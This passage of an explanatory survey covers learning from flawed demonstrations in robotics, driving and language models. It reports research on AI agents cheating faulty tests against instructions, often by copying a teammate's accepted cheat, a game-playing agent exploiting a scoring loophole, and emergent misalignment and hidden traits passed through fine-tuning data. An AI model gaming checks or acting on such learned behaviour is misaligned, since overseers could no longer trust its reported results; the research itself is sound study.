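Finally, it trains a new policy by trial and error to maximise this reward. If a car stays on the road less as the noise increases, the inferred reward favours staying on the road. The new policy can stay on the road more consistently than the demonstrator did.

Brown and colleagues tested D-REX on two simulated robots and seven Atari games. Partly trained programs supplied the demonstrations, one long run for each robot and ten for each game. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. It scored 95 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 59, and 973 with a running robot whose demonstration scored 188. Of these eight tasks, plain cloning beat the best demonstration only in Q\*bert.

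In Pong, the demonstrators won by an average of 3.7 points and D-REX lost by 9.5. In Q\*bert, D-REX scored over 22,000, compared with 850 for the best demonstration, by exploiting a known loophole that allows an almost unlimited score. This is a success by the game's scoring, but perhaps not for a designer who wanted the program to play the game as intended. The results are the best of three training runs for each task. Someone who had only demonstrations could not pick the best run this way, because they would not know the true scores.

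D-REX handles slips well, because adding noise resembles adding more slips, and the learner can see how they worsen a run. It has more difficulty with habits. If a demonstrator always makes a needless detour, the noise disrupts the detour along with the useful behaviour. The runs that D-REX treats as better will then contain more complete detours, and the learner may come to reward them. The tests do not show how often this would happen with human demonstrators.

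### Combining demonstrators who are all wrong

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) start from a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance, and keep every reward function consistent with all the limits. Their method uses neither the noisy-choice model nor rankings.

Suppose we know that the commuter who takes A 80% of the time loses at most half a minute a trip on average, compared with always taking the better route. If A is better by $x$ minutes, the commuter loses $0.2x$, so $x$ is at most 2.5. If B is better by $y$ minutes, the commuter loses $0.8y$, so $y$ is at most 0.625. A second commuter always takes B and also loses at most half a minute, so A can be better by at most 0.5 minutes. We still don't know which route is better, but they differ by at most 0.625 minutes, so the choice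 hardly matters.

This can work even when most demonstrators make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues tested it on a grid with 20 shortcuts, using demonstrators who each knew about only one. In the full group of 20, 19 demonstrators ignored any given shortcut, so following the majority would have meant using none of them. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, the new method's error fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while the error of a method based on noisy choice fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. The noisy-choice method tends to assign high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, and most of these demonstrators often made mistakes. Kim and colleagues also proved that methods that rely on rankings, such as D-REX, can have a large error even when the new method's error is arbitrarily small.

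In a second test, a language model learned to judge answers to arithmetic problems that required five software tools. Each demonstrator could use one tool correctly and made faulty calls to the others. With five demonstrators, the model trained by the new method preferred a correct answer to a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The noisy-choice version averaged 32% across the tests, below the 50% expected from guessing.

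Somebody has to supply the limits, which is the weak point of this approach. Limits that are too strict can exclude the demonstrators' true aims, while limits that are too generous exclude very little. If the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking performance, but this requires an independent way to tell good performance from bad. The limits are the extra information that Armstrong and Mindermann argued a learner must have.

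### When the mistake may be in the records

All these methods try to infer a demonstrator's aims despite errors, but an apparent error may be a good decision based on information missing from the records. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the dataset omits blood pressure, a standard method may infer that B is better and that the doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time. A planner that acted on this inference would give B to all patients, including those who need A.

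Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors chose well, and ask how much information the records would have to be missing for that to be true. Their method first infers an ordinary reward function from the records. It then finds, for each patient, the smallest adjustments to that function that would make the doctors' actions look right. Large adjustments suggest that the records leave out a lot.

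The researchers tested this on real decisions about low blood pressure in intensive care. With all the recorded variables, the ordinary reward function matched 63% of the doctors' actions, and the adjusted ones matched 89%. The adjustments averaged 5.6 in size. When the researchers hid everything except the time, the average rose to 13.7. Restoring some variables that had little bearing on treatment barely changed the average, so the measure seems to respond to relevant information and not just to the number of variables.

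However, large enough adjustments of this kind can explain almost any behaviour, so the closer match is not evidence that the doctors were right. Someone who trusted the records more than the doctors could treat the same adjustments as a measure of medical error. A designer would have to find out what the doctors could see at the bedside to decide between these interpretations.

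## Language models trained on flawed examples

The basic training of a language model is behaviour cloning applied to text. Unlike inferring what drivers or doctors were trying to achieve, it requires no assumptions about how demonstrators choose. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adds up the usual penalties for giving low probability to the demonstrator's action, one for each token. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) calls this total behavioural cloning. In pretraining, the demonstrators are the people who wrote a huge collection of web pages, books and computer code. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training on a much smaller set of example answers written by people or another model. As in the braking example, the penalty does not depend on whether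 the demonstrator was right.

According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training models, a model that learns by imitation can at best match its demonstrator. The chess study shows that a model can exceed this limit when errors are scattered. The guide also points out that imitation can teach only what somebody can demonstrate, which excludes things that people can judge but can't do.

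### What reinforcement learning changes

Many developers follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each problem, a grader scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. In the simplest version that *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) covers, the developer discards answers that earned no reward and fine-tunes the model on the rest, again by next-token prediction, so the model learns to imitate its own successful answers.

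Reinforcement learning can undo a lot of the damage from bad demonstrations. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, fine-tuned a small model on worked solutions to GSM8K, the school math problems from the noisy-teacher experiment. They put realistic errors into some or all of the solutions. Counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right, the model solved 43.6% after training on correct solutions and 13.8% when every solution had an error in its steps, its answer or both. Reinforcement learning then brought both versions to about 60%. With reinforcement learning but no fine-tuning beforehand, the model reached only 35%.

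Even a model fine-tuned on eight three-line examples with wrong sums scored 69.3% after reinforcement learning. Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly taught the model how to lay out an answer, and that it learned to reason later. They tested only one model, on problems that a computer can grade easily. Still, a designer who read the corrupted solutions would have wrongly predicted a bad model. The recovery depended on a grader that had the right answers, so a designer also needs to examine what the grader rewards.

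### Copied falsehoods and bugs

Models can repeat people's mistakes directly when nobody corrects them. *TruthfulQA* (2021) measures these "imitative falsehoods" with questions that people may answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. If people often write that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a model that predicts their writing well will tend to write it too. The large models of 2021 were much less truthful than humans on this test, and the paper expresses doubt that making models bigger would help. The 2021 scores are weak evidence about today's models, which have had far more training of other kinds.

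OpenAI researchers reported a similar problem in 2021 with Codex, an early code-writing model, which wrote worse code when its prompt contained subtle bugs. More recent studies have looked for specific human bugs in models' output. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested models on the kind of code that programmers tend to get wrong. On average, each model completed it correctly 151 times and with a bug 149 times. About 28% of the bugs from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, were identical to bugs people had made before, and for another model the figure was 83%. The paper treats these matches as copying from training data. Some may be coincidences, because a short line of code can go wrong in only a few ways, so a person and a model could make the same mistake independently.

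*Model See, Model Do?* (2026) estimates whether each model had seen the buggy version of the code, the corrected version or both in training. Judged by the lowest and highest probabilities they gave to any token, models favoured the corrected code whatever they had seen. Judged by how unevenly the probabilities were spread, they sometimes favoured the bug if they had seen it. This is some evidence that exposure matters, but it is weaker than the match rates suggest, and neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026.

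A designer could foresee this kind of harm by reading the training data, since any falsehood or bug the model reproduces appears there in much the same form. But there is too much text for anyone to read it all, and a reader who shares a misconception won't notice it.

### Insecure code and unrelated harm

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on insecure code could change its answers to questions unrelated to code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the answers did not mention them. Afterwards, some of the model's answers to unrelated questions praised Nazis, stated falsehoods or gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

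The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the well-known figure of 20% comes from eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions the team had preregistered, the rate was 6%.

Betley's team also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. The team's explanation was that a helpful assistant might write insecure code for a teacher, whereas hiding flaws from a user who wants working software suggests malice.

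Dubiński and colleagues later repeated the teaching control with GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, and put the test questions inside a note about preparing class materials. The rate of misaligned answers rose from nearly zero to 7.1%, even though the note specified that the answer would contain no intentional errors. The rate was only 0.3% with GPT-4o, and it stayed near zero for GPT-4.1 trained on secure code. Including a good reason in the request therefore greatly reduced the problem, but GPT-4.1 still sometimes gave misaligned answers to similar requests.

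### How much bad data it takes

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI mixed good and bad examples in training sets of 6,000 for *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Broad misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were subtly wrong health advice, but for code, the bad examples had to reach 75%.

The threshold can be far lower if the test resembles the training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to plain questions were misaligned. But when they told the model to format its answers as Python strings, 22% were misaligned after training on only 20% insecure code, and some were misaligned even at 5%. A designer who asked only plain questions would have judged all these models safe.

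Adding clean data can strengthen the effect of bad data. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues describe flawed examples that had little effect on their own but taught a model a hidden bad behaviour once the researchers added clean examples of the same kind. They suggest that the clean examples provide a contrast, so the model associates the bad behaviour with whatever feature sets the flawed examples apart and shows it when that feature appears. Someone who tested only the flawed examples would have concluded that they were harmless.

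Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In five of the seven training runs where it appeared, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about its task, writing insecure code. However, the researchers found the stopping point by comparing each model with a copy trained on secure code. A designer who didn't know that the code was insecure would have no such copy, and would have to test the model's general behaviour during training instead, which doesn't require knowing what is wrong with the data.

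The misalignment can also be easy to reverse, at least on the surface. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all of it by training on 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 examples of good conversation and still got misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when the prompt resembled the original code tasks, compared with zero before any fine-tuning.

### Why a narrow flaw spreads

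Wang and colleagues offer an explanation based on the characters that appear in human writing. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the words of many kinds of people, including unpleasant ones. Unpleasant characters are more likely to give bad answers, so fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens such a character in the model, along with its other habits. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest on text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original model's answers misaligned, and weakening it improved a misaligned model's answers.

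That experiment is good evidence that the pattern plays a part, but other researchers explain the effect by the intentions that the data imply or by the training process itself. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the question as still open. Imitation of a bad author can't fully explain the effect, because Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment through reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers and no bad examples to copy.

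It is unclear how much of this applies to honest mistakes. Wang and colleagues note that earlier demonstrations of the effect used answers from models instructed to be wrong, and the bad advice in their own training data was also deliberate. Human demonstrators who try to do well make scattered errors in mostly good work. When Wang's team fine-tuned models on ordinary human writing, broad misalignment appeared only if the model had also become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned beforehand.

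A security expert who read Betley's dataset would have found the flaws and predicted that the model would write insecure programs, but nothing in the dataset would have suggested that it would also give bad medical advice. Reading the answers without the requests would have helped even less, because the teaching version had the same answers. In the advice experiments, subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, so the examples a reader is most likely to miss were at least as harmful. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) adds that sorting examples into good and bad is too crude to identify the ones that cause the effect. Since 2025, however, designers who know this research have had reason to test a model well outside the subject of its training data.

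### Traits hidden in numbers

In emergent misalignment there is at least something wrong with the examples. A student model can also pick up a trait from data in which no reader could find any fault, an effect known as subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
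2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a student on about 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, the word "wolf" appeared in 8.9% of a model's answers before training and in 50.4% after it was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. The 50.4% came from a test with the same standing instructions as in training. With no standing instructions, the figure was 12.9%. The effect also depended on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the model's parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them. When Nief and colleagues trained all the parameters, the effect disappeared. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) likewise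 found that it was usually absent when they did so.

The original experiments, which Alex Cloud and colleagues published in 2025, worked only when the teacher and the student came from the same base model. Two copies of a model respond to changes in their parameters in nearly the same way. If a preference for wolves slightly changes the numbers that the teacher generates, then training a copy to generate those numbers moves its parameters in a similar direction, and the copy acquires some of the preference. A different model might learn to generate the same numbers through parameter changes unrelated to wolves.

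A shared base model helps but isn't essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared small models that differed in their starting parameters, the order of their training data, or both. They counted how many students named the teacher's favourite animal with a higher probability than any control student did. With a shared model, 97% of students passed this mark, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. With different starting parameters and data order, 19% passed it, with a median gain of 0.8 points. The effect also appeared when they trained all the parameters of a small model, so LoRA isn't essential either.

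To test how the trait is passed on, they also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred equally often, which removed any pattern in their order. This kept 40–92% of the effect in one family of models but only 5–36% in another. Earlier studies had found that shuffling the numbers destroyed the effect, so the explanation probably differs between models.

A love of wolves is harmless, but Schreiber and Goldstein note that misalignment can also pass from teacher to student. A designer could not detect it by reading the lists of numbers, because the filter in the second step already removes everything a reader would object to. The designer needs to know where the data came from, including which model wrote them, whether that model shares a base with the student, and how it behaves. A vendor who sells filtered data without naming the teacher keeps the designer from finding this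 out.

### Wrong answers that helped

Bad examples can also make a model better. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues had a large model write out its reasoning on GSM8K problems and kept 594 attempts that ended in a wrong answer. They fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter model on these attempts and tested it on new problems. It solved 40%, compared with 29% after training on correct human-written solutions and 38% after training on the large model's correct attempts. Each figure is the best score reached at any point in training, so the difference between 40% and 38% means little. The lead over training on human solutions is more convincing, and it also appeared when they fine-tuned a larger model.

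Part of the reason is that a wrong final answer doesn't make every step wrong. When the researchers read ten of the large model's wrong attempts, six had only minor problems, such as a slip in arithmetic. Of ten attempts with the right answer, four reached it through fundamentally flawed reasoning. Next-token training teaches a model to copy the steps as well as the answer, so it may learn more from a sound method with one slip than from a lucky guess.

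The other reason is that a model's reasoning is closer in style to what another model would already write, which makes it easier to learn from. On a harder set of problems, having a model rephrase the human solutions without changing their content raised the small model's score from 17% to 20%.

This tolerance has limits. Chandra and colleagues also had the large model write reasoning that was wrong throughout, with invented formulas. On the harder problems, the small model scored 23% after training on attempts with correct answers, 18% when a quarter of the examples were thoroughly wrong, and 8% when all of them were. It had scored 12% before any fine-tuning, so training only on thoroughly wrong examples made it worse. On puzzles that require an exact sequence of operations, it scored 36% after training on correct attempts and 16% after training on wrong ones.

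Other studies mostly agree. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), training on long reasoning with wrong answers lowered a model's accuracy by only 3.2% compared with training on fully correct examples. But *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) found that a model did significantly worse on tests of social bias after training only on reasoning that led to wrong answers. Those errors may have been closer to shared prejudices, which averaging can't remove, than to arithmetic slips.

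These results seem to conflict with emergent misalignment, especially since one of the datasets that caused misalignment at OpenAI consisted of wrong answers about mathematics. Two differences may explain the apparent conflict. The helpful wrong answers were real attempts to solve the problem, while OpenAI's were wrong on purpose. Chandra and colleagues also measured only how many problems the models solved, so they would have missed any change in the models' answers to other questions. Checking final answers is a poor way for a designer to predict what the examples will teach. Reading the steps would be much better, but it takes far longer.

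### Cheating copied without training

A language model can also copy an example in the text it is working from, without any change to its parameters. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions prohibited writing code just to pass the tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Breaking this rule to pass the faulty test counted as cheating.

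Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and shared a record of their code. An automatic check labelled code in the record "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents whose record contained even one accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

The label had a strong influence, and copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But agents could also learn from the code how to get past a test that no honest solution could pass, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had examined the cheat, even though the reviewer had rejected nearly all such cheats. Models also differed, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where its record showed an accepted cheat.

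The tendency to cheat lasted within a conversation. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect disappeared. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem had a faulty test, so it is hard to say how often such copying starts in ordinary use.

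Reading the training data would not have revealed this problem, because the bad example came from a teammate while the system was in use. Testing each agent alone would also have been misleading. Whoever runs the team, often the deployer, controls the shared record. Vaid recommends labelling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings arrive before then. After a teammate warned them about the faulty test, 20% of agents still cheated when a cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record already labelled it as accepted.

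## Finding, down-weighting and tracing bad demonstrations

Robotics researchers can train a robot on all the demonstrations, watch where it fails, and trace the failures back to the demonstrations that contributed to them, instead of judging each demonstration by inspection.

Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, describe a method of this kind called Demo-SCORE:

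1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run versions of the policy saved at several stages of training, and record whether each run succeeds.
3. For each stage except the last, train a small classifier to tell whether a robot's position comes from a successful or a failed run. Keep the classifier that works best on runs from the last stage.
4. Score each demonstration by its average predicted chance of success, and discard those below a threshold.
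5. Retrain on the rest.

In one simulated task, a robot arm had to fit a square nut over a peg. The researchers mixed a skilled person's demonstrations with those of programs that gripped the nut differently. Policies trained on all the demonstrations succeeded 79.9% of the time on average, and Demo-SCORE raised this to 94.4%. Keeping all the demonstrations and adding the robot's own successful runs gave 88.2%. Demo-SCORE reached 92.0% with fewer than 100 trial runs in total, but 88.5% when the researchers skipped the check against a later stage of training.

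Training on the demonstrations selected by Demo-SCORE raised the success rate by almost 30 percentage points on average across four tasks with real robot arms. On a fifth task, filling a cup with jellybeans, the policy trained on all the demonstrations never succeeded, while the one trained on Demo-SCORE's selection succeeded 20% of the time.

Every demonstration in these datasets had succeeded. Demo-SCORE tended to discard those in which a person picked up a strawberry from above or gripped a marker pen by the edge of its cap. People can use these grasps reliably, but the robot could not, so a demonstration can be bad to copy without containing a mistake. The method needs someone to judge each of the robot's runs, and some runs must succeed. For the jellybean task, Chen and colleagues avoided the need for full successes by counting how many of five subtasks the robot completed.

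### Correcting or discounting odd actions

Discarding a whole demonstration also discards its good parts. Sagheb and Losey instead allow the learner to depart slightly from the recorded actions. Their method, Counter-BC, assumes that all the demonstrators meant to show the same policy, so that much of the inconsistency in the data is error. The designer chooses a distance $\Delta$, and training treats every action within that distance of the recorded one as something the demonstrator might have meant. If $C(s,a)$ is this set of actions, training minimises

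$$\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\;\sum_{a'\in C(s,a)} -\hat\pi(a' \mid s)\,\log \pi(a' \mid s)$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the policy's own probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1 within the set. The penalty is low when the policy confidently chooses any one action in the set. Suppose three drivers in the same situation steer 3, 5 and 7 degrees to the left, and $\Delta$ is 2 degrees. Only 5 degrees is close enough to all three, so the policy settles there.

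Sagheb and Losey had 20 people each spend two minutes teaching a robot arm to play air hockey. Policies trained with Counter-BC hit the puck significantly more often than those trained with plain behaviour cloning or two other methods for flawed data. When the training data were recordings of six operators of varying skill moving a can into a bin, Counter-BC's success rate was 21% higher than plain cloning's, a relative gain that would raise a 50% success rate to about 60%. The gain in a car-racing game was 2,370%, mostly because plain cloning did so badly.

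The designer needs a rough idea of how inaccurate the demonstrators are to set $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is zero, Counter-BC is the same as plain cloning. If it is too large, the policy can miss details of the task and do worse than plain cloning. Counter-BC is also unsuited to tasks with several good options. When some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, Sagheb and Losey expect it to settle on one side. A collision also seems possible if each driver passes one metre from the obstacle's centre and $\Delta$ is more than a metre, because the centre is then within $\Delta$ of both recorded actions.

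Another option is to give unusual examples less weight. Training adjusts a policy's parameters slightly after each small batch of examples. Ilboudo, Kobayashi and Sugimoto (2021), in *Adaptive t-Momentum-based Optimization for Unknown Ratio of Outliers in Amateur Data*, weight each adjustment by

$$w = \frac{\nu + d}{\nu + D}$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters, $D$ measures how far the adjustment is from the recent average, and a smaller $\nu$ makes the method down-weight unusual adjustments more strongly. With $\nu = d$, an adjustment that is one standard deviation from the average on every parameter gets a weight of 1, and one that is three standard deviations away gets 0.2.

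The results were mixed. When a robot arm learned to drop a soft cube into a box from only 15 good demonstrations, adding hesitant or poor ones raised its success rate. A second robot had to use three fingers to turn an object. A version that sets $\nu$ automatically got worse at this task when the researchers added 14 flawed demonstrations to 10 good ones, but did better with the 14 flawed ones alone. Ilboudo and colleagues suggest that the two sets of demonstrations may have shown different ways of turning the object, both of which worked, and that the learner could not combine them.

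Neither approach can correct an error that most demonstrators share. If the three drivers all steer 4 degrees too far left, the recorded angles become 7, 9 and 11 degrees, and Counter-BC learns 9. Ilboudo and colleagues assume that less than half of the data is flawed. If most drivers roll through stop signs, a method that discounts outliers would discount the full stops and favour the drivers who break the law.

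### Tracing behaviour to demonstrations

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one example had been missing from its training data, without retraining the model. It calculates the effect of giving the example slightly less weight and assumes that removing it entirely would have a proportionally larger effect. Suppose a model recommends the average of 100 recorded doses, which is 5 milligrams, and one record is 15 milligrams. The influence function estimates that removing this record would lower the recommendation by 0.1 milligrams, and the exact answer is 0.101. Estimates for neural networks are less reliable because they require further approximations.

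For a robot, the designer wants to know how a demonstration affects success, which depends on a long series of actions. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate this from trial runs. For each action $a'$ that the robot took in a situation $s'$, they estimate how much more likely it would become if training gave slightly more weight to a demonstrated action $a$ in situation $s$. If $\psi$ is this estimate, the influence of a whole demonstration $\xi$ is the average over runs $\tau$ of

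$$\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)$$

where $R(\tau)$ is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and $H$ is the number of steps. A demonstration gets a high score if it encouraged the actions in successful runs, and a low one if it encouraged the actions in failed runs. The designer then removes the lowest-scoring demonstrations and retrains.

Agia and colleagues tested this on a robot that had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place, and the rest picked it up and repositioned it first. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The policy trained on all the demonstrations always slid the bin and always failed. After curation with CUPID, the robot succeeded 84% to 88% of the time. Demo-SCORE could not help because there were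 no successful runs to learn from.

In another task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, vertically if another book lay on top of it and horizontally if not. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls were more common against a white background. The policy learned to rely on the background and succeeded in 44% of trials with a white background, often bringing the upper book down. CUPID gave low scores to horizontal pulls with a white background, and removing many of them raised the success rate to 84%.

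The demonstrators had made no mistake in either task. Sliding worked with the original bin, and each horizontal pull was right for its book. A low CUPID score therefore means that a demonstration contributed to failures under the test conditions, not that the demonstrator made a mistake. Demonstrations labeled as low quality can also be useful. In simulated tasks, a competing method selected demonstrations with better quality labels than CUPID did, but the policies trained on CUPID's selections did at least as well. The amount of data a designer should remove varies greatly by task. About 15% of the data was enough for one simulated task, while in another, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

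### Could this show who caused a failure?

The same calculation could rank demonstrations by how much they encouraged the robot's actions in a single failed run. The ranking would give an investigator a useful lead, but it would rarely prove that one person's demonstration caused the failure. If 80 people show a robot how to slide a bin, the robot will still slide it when any one of their demonstrations is removed. CUPID adds up the effects of individual demonstrations and ignores how they interact, a limitation that Agia and colleagues acknowledge. Interactions can be important, as with the flawed examples that taught a language model a hidden behaviour only when researchers added clean ones.

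The scores are also noisy when there are few trial runs. Agia and colleagues found that the ranking of demonstrations became stable after 25 to 100 runs, depending on the task. They point out that curation only requires ranking helpful demonstrations above harmful ones. Blaming a particular person would require measuring each demonstration's effect more precisely. The experiments also removed or added many demonstrations at once, so they are better evidence about groups of demonstrations than about individual ones.

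A more direct test would be to retrain the policy without one person's demonstrations and compare the failure rates. However, if this cut the failure rate from 16% to 15%, each version would need more than 10,000 trials before the difference reached twice its standard error. Even a clear difference in failure rates might not explain a particular failure. The case against a demonstrator is stronger if nobody else demonstrated the situation in which the robot failed and the robot repeated something unusual that this person did.

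### Rare demonstrations that are worth keeping

The bin task also shows how curation can remove the wrong demonstrations. Agia and colleagues compared CUPID with a method that favours predictable demonstrations. That method rated picking up the bin as lower quality because people did it in more varied ways, and the resulting policies still relied on sliding. CUPID had the same problem when the researchers combined it with their own quality score, although that score had helped in a knot-tying task.

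Scoring by trial runs can also fail by missing rare events. If an emergency arises once in 1,000 runs, a designer who makes 100 runs has a 90% chance of never seeing one. Demonstrations of how to handle the emergency may then seem useless, or even harmful if they are slow. Chen and colleagues warn that Demo-SCORE can narrow the range of situations a policy is prepared for, and they recommend it only for the final stage of training.

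Unusually slow or cautious behaviour may be especially valuable. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (Hanslope and Aitchison, 2023) uses a game in which a player walks along a cliff and sometimes moves in a random direction. The player can accept a penalty to move more carefully, which makes a random move less likely. A standard form of inverse reinforcement learning that had no information about care greatly underestimated how bad it was to fall, even with 10,000 recorded runs. A method that used the player's level of care recovered the severity of a fall from only 10 runs by a person. The game was tiny, the player was one of the researchers, and the study did not test the effect of pruning the data. But a filter that removed slow or unusual runs could easily have removed this information.

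### Using a reward to go beyond the demonstrator

A designer who can score the results of actions does not have to decide in advance which demonstrations are good. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, combined copying with trial and error. As the robot practises, it learns to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after an action. A rule called the Q-filter then applies the penalty for departing from the demonstration only when

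$$Q(s,a_{\text{demo}}) > Q(s,\pi(s))$$

that is, when the demonstrated action seems better than the policy's own choice, $\pi(s)$. The policy stops copying wherever it appears to have found something better.

Nair and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations of stacking blocks in virtual reality, some of which included dropped blocks. With three blocks, their full method succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 1% for behaviour cloning and 0% for trial and error alone. With six blocks, the best version succeeded 32% of the time. The Q-filter's contribution to these results is unclear. Removing it slowed learning with three blocks, but results on longer tasks were mixed, and the researchers could do only one or two training runs for the longest. They had also rejected more than half of their original demonstrations by hand because the tower fell over.

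Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, dropped the penalty for departing from demonstrations. Their learner uses the reward recorded with each demonstrated action and lowers its value estimates for actions nobody demonstrated. It therefore follows the demonstrator by default, but it can learn to avoid a demonstrated action if the recorded result was bad. They report that this method worked better than earlier ones in two driving games and tolerated considerable noise in the demonstrations.

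Some recent driving systems do not copy human driving. The main example comes from *DriveZero* (2026), a September report from the carmaker Xiaomi. Its first component, DriveRL, learned by trial and error in simulated traffic built from 922,703 recorded scenes. The recordings supplied the starting situations and destinations, but training never rewarded DriveRL for matching the human driver. The designers wrote a reward with penalties for serious failures, a bonus for reaching the goal, and six scores for safety, compliance and comfort. They multiplied the six scores, so getting 0.5 instead of 1 on any one of them would halve that part of the reward.

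Xiaomi's team tested DriveRL on nuPlan, a benchmark that puts software in control of a simulated car for 15 seconds at a time and scores its driving out of 100. They compared it with a replay of what the human driver did in the same scene. The other vehicles also replay their recorded movements in one version of the test, and react to the car in the other.

| Test set | Human replay, others replayed | DriveRL, others replayed | Human replay, others react | DriveRL, others react |
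|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | 93.53 | 95.16 | 80.32 | 94.25 |
| Test14-hard | 85.96 | 89.97 | 68.80 | 89.18 |
| Test14-random | 94.03 | 94.50 | 75.86 | 95.00 |

DriveRL scored higher in all six comparisons. The large differences when other vehicles react are weak evidence about human ability, because a recording cannot respond when the traffic around it changes. When everything else follows the recording, DriveRL leads by 0.5 to 4 points. *TerraZero* (2026) reports that another policy trained without demonstrations, by driving among copies of itself, outscored the specialised planners that had led the Val14 test.

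DriveRL receives the exact positions of other road users, which a real car must estimate from its sensors. Xiaomi's team therefore trained a second system, DriveZero, to produce DriveRL's trajectories from camera images. On a different benchmark, NAVSIM, DriveZero scored 94.8, the same as the human drivers, and a version trained with additional simulated scenes scored 95.3. That version scored higher than the human drivers on progress (92.5 against 87.5), but slightly lower on avoiding collisions (99.2 against 100) and staying on the drivable area (99.4 against 100). DriveZero is also trained to predict the benchmark's score and chooses the trajectory with the highest prediction, whereas the human drivers were not trying to maximize that score.

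Much of the benefit of replacing human trajectories came from variety. A smaller model scored 93.92 when trained on human trajectories and 93.61 when trained on DriveRL's. A recording contains only the route the driver took, but DriveRL can also drive to other destinations from the same starting point. The score rose to 94.41 only when the researchers added these extra drives.

DriveZero cannot pick up a driver's habit of rolling through stop signs by imitation, but it can still learn to roll through them if the reward permits it. The DriveZero report shows scenes in which human drivers hesitated on a clear road and the software drove on. Some of those drivers may have been too timid, and others may have noticed something missing from the data. Removing the demonstrators' errors in this way makes the designers' choice of reward and the accuracy of their simulator much more important.

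### What a careful designer can detect

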